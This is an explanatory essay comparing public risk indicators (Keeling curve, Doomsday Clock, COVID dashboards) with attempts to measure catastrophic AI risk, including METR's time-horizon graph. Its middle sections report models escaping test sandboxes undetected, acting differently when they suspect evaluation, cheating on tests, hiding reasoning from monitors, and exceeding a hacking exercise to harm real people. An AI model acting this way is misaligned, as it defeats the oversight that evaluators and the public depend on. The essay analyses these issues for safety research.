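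Invisibility cannot be the whole explanation, because Kearney also gives ozone as an example of something people cannot see or smell, and governments had signed the Montreal Protocol seven years before her paper. Ozone had the shield metaphor and the link to skin cancer to make up for its invisibility, but CO2 had neither, and fossil fuels were also costlier to give up than CFCs.

The Keeling curve also differs from the ozone hole in that it tracks a cause of damage rather than the damage itself. Its closest ozone counterpart is the level of chlorine over Antarctica. Measuring a cause gives an earlier warning, but people have to accept the scientific theory linking that cause to harm before the measurement worries them.

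The curve is also a poor guide to whether a policy is working. Suppose the world cut its CO2 emissions by a tenth in one year. About half of what people emit stays in the air, so if CO2 is rising by 2.5 ppm a year, emissions are equivalent to about 5 ppm, and a tenth of that is about 0.5 ppm. If oceans and plants absorbed as much as before, CO2 would still rise by about 2 ppm and set another record. Natural variation could easily hide the difference. The annual rise at Mauna Loa fell from 3.33 ppm in 2024 to 2.23 ppm in 2025, according to EcoPortal, without any such cut in emissions.

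Some campaigners think they relied too much on figures like these. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026) is a climate campaigner's account of years spent making better graphs in the hope that people who understood the facts would put pressure on governments. The campaigner now thinks arguments about daily life, such as school days lost to summer heat, made people care. This is one person's experience, but it agrees with Kearney's argument.

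The record's fame has not made it secure either. In November 2022, lava buried more than a mile of the road to the observatory, and scientists had to measure from a neighbouring volcano until NOAA staff could fly in by helicopter and restart the equipment on solar power. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the observatory was facing funding cuts.

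### A judgement in the form of a clock

The Doomsday Clock first appeared in June 1947 on the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb. Midnight represents global catastrophe, and the clock initially showed seven minutes to midnight. According to History Hit's *What is the Doomsday Clock?*, the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the time himself until he died in 1973. He first moved the hands in October 1949, putting them forward four minutes after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb.

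The *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board now sets the Doomsday Clock once a year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to a press release reprinted by CNDP India (2026). Members of the Science and Security Board look at figures such as the number of nuclear weapons and the level of CO2, which the Keeling curve records, but they have no formula for turning these figures into minutes. In answers to readers' questions reprinted by Transcend, the *Bulletin* says the Clock is not a forecasting tool.

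The Doomsday Clock was farthest from midnight in December 1991, when the Cold War was ending. The *Bulletin* moved the hands back seven minutes in one step, to 17 minutes to midnight, according to its archive article *A new era* (2023). The current setting of 85 seconds, announced in January 2026, is the closest to midnight so far.

Comparisons of the Clock's settings between years mean little. Lifehacker Australia's *How the Doomsday Clock works* (2018) explains that the Clock covered only nuclear danger until 2007, when the *Bulletin* added climate change. The hands stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the first hydrogen bomb tests, and again in 2018, but the panel was judging a different set of dangers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the hands stayed at seven minutes because the crisis ended before anyone could reset them, so the Clock showed far less danger then than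 it does now.

AI is one of several dangers behind the Doomsday Clock's current setting. In the section on new technologies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board worries about AI in nuclear command systems, AI-designed pathogens and the spread of false information, and criticises the US government for revoking an order on AI safety. It does not discuss AI systems escaping human control. ifeng's Chinese-language article *Only 85 Seconds from "Extinction"* (2026) reported that by September Daniel Holz, a physicist at the University of Chicago who works with the *Bulletin*, was calling AI an extremely urgent threat. The Clock still stood at 85 seconds. Because it combines all the dangers into a single setting, nobody can tell how much of that setting is due to AI.

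Critics say the Clock does not measure anything. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, quoted in the Durango Herald, said it gauged the "strong feeling of urgency" among the people who run it. That seems right, though the feelings of a well-informed panel are still some evidence. The clock face makes their opinion look like a measurement. Scripps and NOAA could resolve a disagreement between readings of 440 and 432 ppm by checking each other's gas cylinders. But if a second panel of experts set the Clock at four minutes to midnight, no one could show which panel was wrong, because a minute of danger has no definition.

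### IMD's AI Safety Clock

IMD, a business school in Switzerland, has copied the idea for AI. Midnight on its clock is the point at which "uncontrolled" AGI, meaning AGI acting without human oversight, could do significant harm. IMD launched the clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. An earlier version of its *AI Safety Clock* page shows 24 minutes in the first half of 2025. In September 2025, IMD (2025) moved the clock four minutes closer, to 20, the largest single move so far. In March 2026, IMD (2026) moved it to 18.

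IMD collects news from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 feeds and combines it with expert opinion. According to its *AI Safety Clock*, the school considers how well AI reasons, how independently it acts and how far it can affect the physical world, and effective regulation could turn the clock back. Its reasons for the March 2026 setting included the release of four major models within 25 days, new business tools for managing AI agents, and the Pentagon's pressure on AI companies to remove safeguards. IMD does not explain how much each of these counted or how it converts them into minutes.

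The clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months. At that rate it would reach midnight in the summer of 2028, but this isn't a forecast, since IMD never defined a minute as an amount of time or risk. Graphs of AI capability are at least based on tests that other people can repeat. IMD says that it cannot predict when uncontrolled AI will arrive. It also says that it wants to raise awareness without causing alarm, though a countdown to midnight is an odd choice for that purpose.

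### A count of people nearby

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people could check a daily count of cases in their own town. Ensheng Dong and Lauren Gardner of Johns Hopkins University put a map of confirmed cases online on 22 January 2020, when there were only a few hundred, nearly all in China. Governments and newspapers soon built similar dashboards, web pages with regularly updated figures. *Features Constituting Actionable COVID-19 Dashboards* (Ivanković et al., 2021) examined 158 of them from 53 countries and rated only 20 as highly actionable, meaning that the figures suited the decisions their users had to make.

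People did respond to local figures. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile phone records to track visits to more than two million American businesses in the spring of 2020. They compared nearby places under different rules to separate the effect of legal orders from that of personal choice. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, of which the orders explained only 7. Visits started falling before the orders began, and fell more in counties that had reported more COVID deaths. Customers also switched from crowded shops to quieter ones, which suggests they were avoiding infection and not just spending less.

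This is better evidence of a public response than exists for the Keeling curve or either clock. But the study used death counts, not case counts, and people were also watching the news and hearing from friends who were ill. The study shows that people reacted to reports of danger nearby, but not how much the dashboards added to that reaction.

Case counts had a serious weakness because they depended on testing. Suppose 10,000 people in a city catch the virus in a week. If testing finds a quarter of them, the dashboard shows 2,500 new cases. If the city opens more test centres and finds half, the dashboard shows 5,000, even though the number of infections is the same. If infections then double to 20,000 while detection falls back to a quarter, the dashboard still shows 5,000 and the outbreak appears stable.

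These detection rates are realistic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that about one in four American infections was reported between February 2020 and September 2021. Early on, the share was lower and varied widely by place. Havers and colleagues (2020) tested stored blood samples for antibodies at ten American sites and estimated that there had been 6 to 24 times as many infections as reported cases.

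In June 2020 Donald Trump told a rally that more testing found more cases, and that he had asked officials to slow the testing down. He was right that more testing finds more cases, but less testing would have reduced only the count, and would probably have increased infections by leaving more people unaware that they were contagious. Because case counts depend on the amount of testing, epidemiologists also watched hospital admissions, deaths and the share of tests that came back positive. Counts of AI incidents have a similar problem, because they can rise when reporting improves, even if the danger hasn't grown.

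### When the numbers become routine

People also get used to a number they see every day. *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* (Stevens, Oh and Taylor, 2021) compared 1,465 news articles with the tweets that shared them over 11 months. Tweets were more likely to express anxiety when the article they shared did, but this association weakened as the American death toll rose.

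People's behavior changed less than their feelings did. Petherick and colleagues (2021) looked for "pandemic fatigue" in surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020, and found that people gradually kept less distance from one another but wore masks more. Distancing is tiring and lonely, while wearing a mask takes little effort and soon becomes a habit. Some of the decline in fear may also have been reasonable, since people were learning who was most at risk. As interest in the case counts fell, they also became less accurate, because by 2022 many people were testing themselves at home and not reporting the results. Johns Hopkins stopped updating its map in March 2023.

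The evidence for the other two icons is thinner. When CO2 set a record in 2026, a climate scientist told Scientific American that for many in his field it was "another record in the wrong direction". The Doomsday Clock is also running out of room. The Journal's *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) notes that the *Bulletin* has switched from counting minutes to counting seconds. The panel announced the closest setting ever in 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026, and the last two moves were one second and four seconds. Few people probably feel the difference between 89 seconds and 85. *Notes from the other existential risk* goes further and says that constant warnings of doom led to denial and helplessness about climate change, but it offers no measurements to support this.

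### The three icons on the six features

| Feature | Keeling curve | Doomsday Clock | COVID case counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Yes: two laboratories get almost the same figure | No: a panel chooses the setting | Partly: the count changes with testing |
| Visible | Yes, as a graph | Yes: anyone can read a clock | Yes: maps and daily totals |
| Personal | Weakly | Weakly: the danger is to everyone at once | Yes: neighbours and relatives are ill |
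| Attributable | Yes: the rise follows fossil fuel use | No: one setting combines several dangers | Yes: a test identifies the virus |
| Timely | Yes: it began decades before the worst damage | Unclear: nobody knows how far off midnight is | Too late for those infected, in time to protect others |
| Actionable | Partly: the remedy is known but expensive | Weakly: the remedies range from arms control to climate policy | Yes: people can stay at home or wear a mask |

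IMD's clock would score much like the Doomsday Clock, although it is easier to interpret because it covers only AI.

The three kinds of number also differ in how easily they can be defended to a hostile audience. Skeptics can repeat a measurement with other instruments, or ask how many tests lie behind a count. With a judgement, they can examine only the panel that made it, so the argument quickly turns to whether its members are biased. This matters for AI because a new clock requires little more than a committee and a website, and companies with a great deal of money at stake have strong reasons to question it.

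Of the three, COVID case counts had the strongest effect on behaviour, even though they were much less accurate than the Keeling curve. They recorded harm that had already happened, which is normally too late for a warning. But an epidemic harms new people in the same way every day, so yesterday's cases were a useful warning about tomorrow's. A count of AI catastrophes could not provide such a warning if humanity could not recover from the first one.

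## Why catastrophic AI risk has no natural indicator

Nobody has found a quantity that tracks catastrophic AI risk the way carbon dioxide levels track climate risk or positive tests track an epidemic. There are five main reasons to think nobody will.

1. The danger depends on what AI systems can do, what they tend to do, what they have access to and how well people guard against them. No single quantity covers all of these.
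2. The worst harms would come from systems more capable than today's, so the harm done so far is a poor guide.
3. Harm may appear abruptly once systems pass some threshold.
4. AI systems can react to being measured.
5. The same capabilities bring benefits, and each advance soon feels normal.

Several of these reasons applied to ozone as well, at least in part, so they cannot all be fatal.

### Several causes at once

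According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the harm an AI agent can do increases with its access and the stakes of its work, and also depends on its abilities, its tendencies and the safeguards around it. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on eight separate claims to argue that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One is that Anthropic's models probably have no strong hidden abilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

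These factors can move in opposite directions. Suppose that companies give AI agents a million sensitive tasks a year, that agents attempt something harmful in one task out of 100,000, and that monitoring misses a tenth of the attempts. The agents then make ten attempts, and one succeeds. If next year's model makes such attempts half as often, its developer can truthfully report an improvement. But if companies also give it four times as many tasks, it will make 20 attempts, and if monitoring misses a fifth of them, four will succeed.

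Something similar happened when AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. ifeng's Chinese-language report *AI Learns "Mental Arithmetic"* (2026) gives the results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The model refused in 64 per cent of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. One could fairly describe Mythos 5.2 as a model that usually refuses to escape, or as one whose attempts succeed undetected more than three times as often as those of its predecessors.

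A danger with several causes can still have a single indicator. When the causes are hard to separate, people usually measure the outcome. Road deaths depend on speed, alcohol, weather and car design, and governments count the deaths. The ozone hole also had several causes, and one instrument at Halley Bay recorded their combined effect. Catastrophic AI risk has no outcome to measure yet because the catastrophe has not happened.

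### Why the harm so far is a poor guide

As of July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. It had previously rated this risk as very low (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then assessed Anthropic's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

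METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

If models are safe mainly because they are too weak to cause serious harm, their safety record is little evidence of how safe stronger models will be.

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it counted weeks of public use without major incidents as evidence of low risk. That is reasonable for the same model doing the same kinds of work, but it is weaker evidence about a successor with new abilities and wider access.

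The early harms of ozone loss were small versions of the later ones, since a slightly thinner layer means a few more skin cancers. It is much less clear that an AI agent that oversteps its instructions to finish a task is a small version of an AI that takes control from humans. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, finds that crime, false information and failures of critical systems already do real harm, but that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain insufficiently understood. Until they are better understood, a count of today's harms can't indicate the level of catastrophic risk.

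### Harm that appears suddenly

A system can improve steadily and still become dangerous quite suddenly. Suppose it could seize control of something important only by completing 20 steps in a row, with no second chances. If it completes each step 80 per cent of the time, the whole plan works about 1 per cent of the time (0.8^20). At 90 per cent per step, the plan works about 12 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, about 82 per cent. Someone counting successful plans would see almost none for a long time and then a great many. Real plans would be messier, since steps differ in difficulty and a system might be able to try again.

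The other worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it is hard to put confident limits on the risk even a few months ahead. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says nobody knows whether this process will suddenly produce systems capable of toppling states.

Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for automated research, but even people with inside access may disagree about whether its models have reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily judge for themselves. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic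 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A threshold mainly makes measurements of harm less useful as a warning, and people can measure a cause instead. Atmospheric chlorine was rising long before Antarctic ozone collapsed, though scientists only learned where the threshold was after chlorine had passed it.

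The other reply is that society changes slowly even when technology does not. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. This argument is persuasive for medicine and most other businesses, but less reassuring for an AI system that does not need anyone to adopt it, such as one that breaks into computers.

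There may also be no single threshold to find. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that many people came to see the target of limiting global warming to 1.5°C as a cliff edge, though scientists had never described it as one. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. The same could happen with an announced date or definition for AGI.

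### Systems that notice the test

Measuring the ozone over Halley Bay did not change it, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it could be under test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Current models often recognise when they are being tested. AISI, which published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026, found that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

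Anthropic tries to measure how often its models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than just consider it. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states goes through transcripts of tests, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model seems to have treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how much treating a situation as a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

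Recorded misbehaviour can fall sharply from one model to the next just because the newer model recognises more tests. A hypothetical model misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects half of all tests, evaluators will record misbehaviour in 5 per cent of them. If its successor has the same tendencies but suspects 96 per cent of tests, they will record 0.4 per cent, less than a twelfth of the earlier rate.

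Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 works like this, but the ambiguity has already caused a dispute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being evaluated. In March, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic over Opus 4.6 had also been about evaluation awareness (METR 2026).

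Test awareness can make models look safer than they are, but it may also make them look more dangerous, so researchers may not be able to correct for it in just one direction. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. Believing that nothing was real may therefore have made it behave worse, but it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The AISI team recommends treating such behaviour as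 important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

The best answer to evaluation awareness is probably to watch what models do in ordinary use. Researchers caught Volkswagen in a similar way. The company had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. But watching AI models in use is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One of these is that models write out their reasoning, where a monitor can read it. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any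 working. The previous best was about six minutes, ifeng reports.

Developers can also react to alignment tests by training a model until it scores well. The model may then have learned to behave well or only to pass the tests, and Cotra says it is hard to tell which.

### Useful and soon familiar

Nearly everyone who accepts climate science sees rising carbon dioxide levels as bad news, whereas rising AI capability is also good news for patients, programmers and shareholders. *Notes from the other existential risk* remarks that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. A model that is better at finding flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

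Like AI, CFCs were useful, but governments could ban them because another gas could keep food cold. AI is harder to replace because people want the capability itself.

Steady progress also tends to sound routine. METR (2026) reported in June that Mythos 5 had completed some tasks that no public model it had tested could do, and described the result as consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". This description was fair but unlikely to alarm anyone. If the trend is steep, each on-trend model can still be a large step, but people get used to hearing the same kind of news, as they did with COVID-19 figures.

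Getting used to a technology may be the right response. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. People can still measure a danger they are used to, but the measurement is less likely to alarm them. Familiarity is therefore a reason to expect an indicator that attracts little attention, rather than no indicator at all.

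### Scientists had to build the ozone indicator too

Ozone loss had no natural indicator either. Nobody at Halley Bay could have noticed it by looking up, and scientists needed instruments, decades of readings and maps to show it as a hole. On this view, AI risk may simply be at an earlier stage, and requiring a natural indicator is unfair because hardly any danger has one.

Partial measures of AI danger already exist. AISI has studied the abilities of more than 30 advanced systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology, and METR estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

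However, from 1974 the people who built the ozone indicator had a theory that identified the cause and the quantity it would change. For AI, Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. The ozone researchers could also keep using the same instrument, whereas AI tests become too easy as models improve. By the time of Anthropic's February 2026 report, its models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR has the same problem with its own tests. In June, it tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could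 not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

One strength of capability tests is that models can hide an ability more easily than they can fake one, so passing a test is better evidence than failing it. But a pass doesn't guarantee that the model has the ability, because models sometimes cheat. AISI says the cheating it detects is a lower bound on the total.

### Disagreement about whether there is a large danger

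While scientists were still arguing over what had caused the ozone hole, they could all use the same readings, and they would all have counted an increase in ozone as good news. AI experts often disagree about whether a result is good or bad news. A fall in recorded misbehaviour might mean that models are safer, or that they more often behave well because they detect a possible test. A year without a catastrophe might mean that safeguards work, or that models were still too weak to cause one.

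People also disagree about what to worry about. According to Cotra, the misalignment incidents of 2026 and the faster pace of progress have convinced some researchers and industry leaders that the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing development. The journalist Glyn Moody finds the incidents worrying but objects to how people describe them. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), he says that calling agents "rogue" treats software as human and obscures other important issues.

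Kapoor and colleagues reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome every human obstacle. They find this belief among AI chief executives and, to their surprise, among some of the industry's strongest critics. They want many defences against AI risks, not only alignment, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

Each of these views implies a different indicator. Someone who fears a sudden loss of control wants to know what the newest models inside AI companies can do and how often they disobey instructions. Someone who expects institutions to set the pace would rather know how quickly businesses adopt AI and how well hospitals or power grids withstand attacks. A government that made one of these figures its main indicator would be endorsing a theory of how AI goes wrong, and people who reject that theory would have little reason to accept the figure as a measure of risk.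 Averaging the figures would not help, because experts would then disagree about how to weight them.

Secrecy makes the disagreement harder to resolve. Cotra argues that people lack a shared understanding of even the current risk, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so other scientists can draw their own conclusions.

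Both sides are interested in whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research on their own. Kapoor and colleagues say that most tests of self-improvement use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended work. In their first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that agents had written. The researchers plan to repeat the trials regularly with newer models, partly to get early warning of AI's effects. If reviewers began accepting the papers, both sides would have to take notice. Most of the public probably would not, because the acceptance rate of machine-written papers feels far less personal than the risk of skin cancer.

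## Graphs of rising AI capability

The best-known graph in AI plots the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR first published it in March 2025. Like the Keeling curve, it keeps climbing, but investors cite it as good news while people who fear AI cite it as a warning.

### How METR places a model on the graph

The graph's vertical axis shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

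1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, it mostly relies on expert estimates.
2. It gives the AI model tools, such as the ability to run code, and has it attempt each task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
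3. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success for each task length. Task length goes in as a logarithm, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and plots that length against the model's release date.

As a formula, the chance p that a model completes a task of human length t is

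p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

where h is the 50 per cent time horizon and b is the slope, meaning how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half.

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours and, for illustration, a slope of 0.6. An 80 per cent chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task length must be halved 2.31 times, from 12 hours to about 2.4. On the same curve, the horizon for 98 per cent success is about eight minutes.

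In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the graph's main creators, says some tasks are not worth giving to an AI that is less than 98 per cent reliable. METR cannot measure horizons at 99 per cent reliability, because it would need about 300 varied tasks at every length, with almost none of them faulty. If mistakes made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible, a perfect model would score 98 per cent and its measured 99 per cent horizon would be zero.

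### How fast the line rises

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they thought the pace might have picked up in 2024. They estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of that update, calculates that the horizons of recent models were doubling about every three and a half months. A New York Times article from that spring, reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, puts the doubling time at three to four months.

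Over 24 months, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11 (2^(24/7)), while doubling every four months multiplies it by 64 (2^6). If a model started at two hours, its successors would reach about 22 hours at the slower rate and 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, at the faster one.

Individual points are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, a difference equal to two years of progress at the original rate. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

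The trend can be reliable even though the individual points are uncertain, because the points span such a wide range. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of a few seconds at most. Going from two seconds to 4 hours 49 minutes takes about 13 doublings. If the 4 hours 49 minutes figure is wrong by a factor of two, the total changes by one doubling, and the average doubling time changes by less than a tenth.

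In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) independently reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. However, a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

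The recent acceleration is less certain than the long-run trend. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, and Kwa reports a colleague's warning that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaces METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 models, and finds that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the line's rise may come from models passing through ranges where longer tasks are barely harder. Still, Epoch AI, a research group, also found an acceleration around 2024 in three of the four capability measures it examined.

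### How the graph reached the public

METR had about 30 staff when the New York Times visited in April 2026. The newspaper's article describes Wall Street investors studying METR's graph for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or fading, and companies competing for the highest score. It adds that people have said, with perhaps only slight exaggeration, that the graph is holding up the global stock market. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the graph first introduced many people to the idea that AI will be a big deal. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

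Much of this success comes from the graph's units. Most AI test scores mean nothing to outsiders, but everybody knows what an hour of work is. This familiarity also makes the graph easy to misread.

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long a task would take a person. The most common mistake is to read them as how long an AI can work alone, but AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

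The horizon doesn't apply to every kind of work, though some people assume it does. METR's tasks are mainly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they suit someone with no background knowledge of the project, such as a new freelancer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found that horizons grew at similar rates but from very different levels. Kwa says they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen, and he puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

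News reports have simplified the graph further. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. But a doubled horizon does not mean an AI is twice as good at anything in particular, and Kwa points out that it does not double how much work people can automate. Even if the AI needs help half as often, its failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

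Some people also read the line as a measure of danger, but capability is only one of the factors that the danger depends on.

### What critics say, and METR's replies

The graph's long-run trend has survived reanalysis. The researcher Nathan Witkin wrote in January 2026 that the graph's methods were so flawed that it was "a hair's breadth from being totally useless", according to the New York Times. That is too strong a criticism of the long-run trend, but narrower criticisms are harder to dismiss.

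METR's original set had only about 170 tasks, few of them long. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 in the length range that mattered for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could considerably lengthen a model's measured time horizon. Most of the 14 were machine-learning tasks and cybersecurity puzzles, which AI companies train on heavily. The post argues that METR measures exactly what the companies are working on, so the results may not carry over to other work. It does not accuse the companies of training their models to score well on the graph.

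METR largely accepts this. Kwa agrees that the small number of tasks has become a problem as models have improved. He also says that companies can train a model on anything software can grade, so to avoid overrating models entirely, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do. METR has since enlarged its task set, but the set is still biased towards work with checkable answers.

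There is good evidence that AI does better on tests than in ordinary work. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard coding test. In a randomised trial a year earlier, METR had found that programmers using AI tools took 19 per cent longer, although they thought they had been about 20 per cent faster. Its follow-up in early 2026 estimated a real speed-up of about 20 per cent, which is much less than the graph might lead people to expect.

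*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. People outside METR had derived these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, so the comparison counts mainly against those who extrapolate the trend and apply it to real research. METR had found in 2025 that agents do worse on messier tasks.

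Kwa defends cautious extrapolation. He thinks the most important results were the long-run slope and the original trend's forecast of a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. But the date depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from the central estimate for Opus 4.5, the horizon would reach 167 hours in late 2028 if it doubled every seven months, and in spring 2027 if it doubled every three and a half months.

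He is warier of time horizons of months or years, because people usually work with others on projects that long, and METR's tasks involve no collaboration. In one well-known forecasting model, varying a single assumption about how the doubling time will change can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### When models outgrow the tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model completes nearly all tasks of up to 16 hours, its 50 per cent point lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures. This happened in June 2026, when METR could not find an upper limit for Mythos 5. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, had warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

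Longer tasks are expensive to time. If three professionals each complete a 100-hour task, METR has to pay for 300 hours of skilled work to measure how long that one task takes people, and by the time they finish, a newer model may be able to do it easily.

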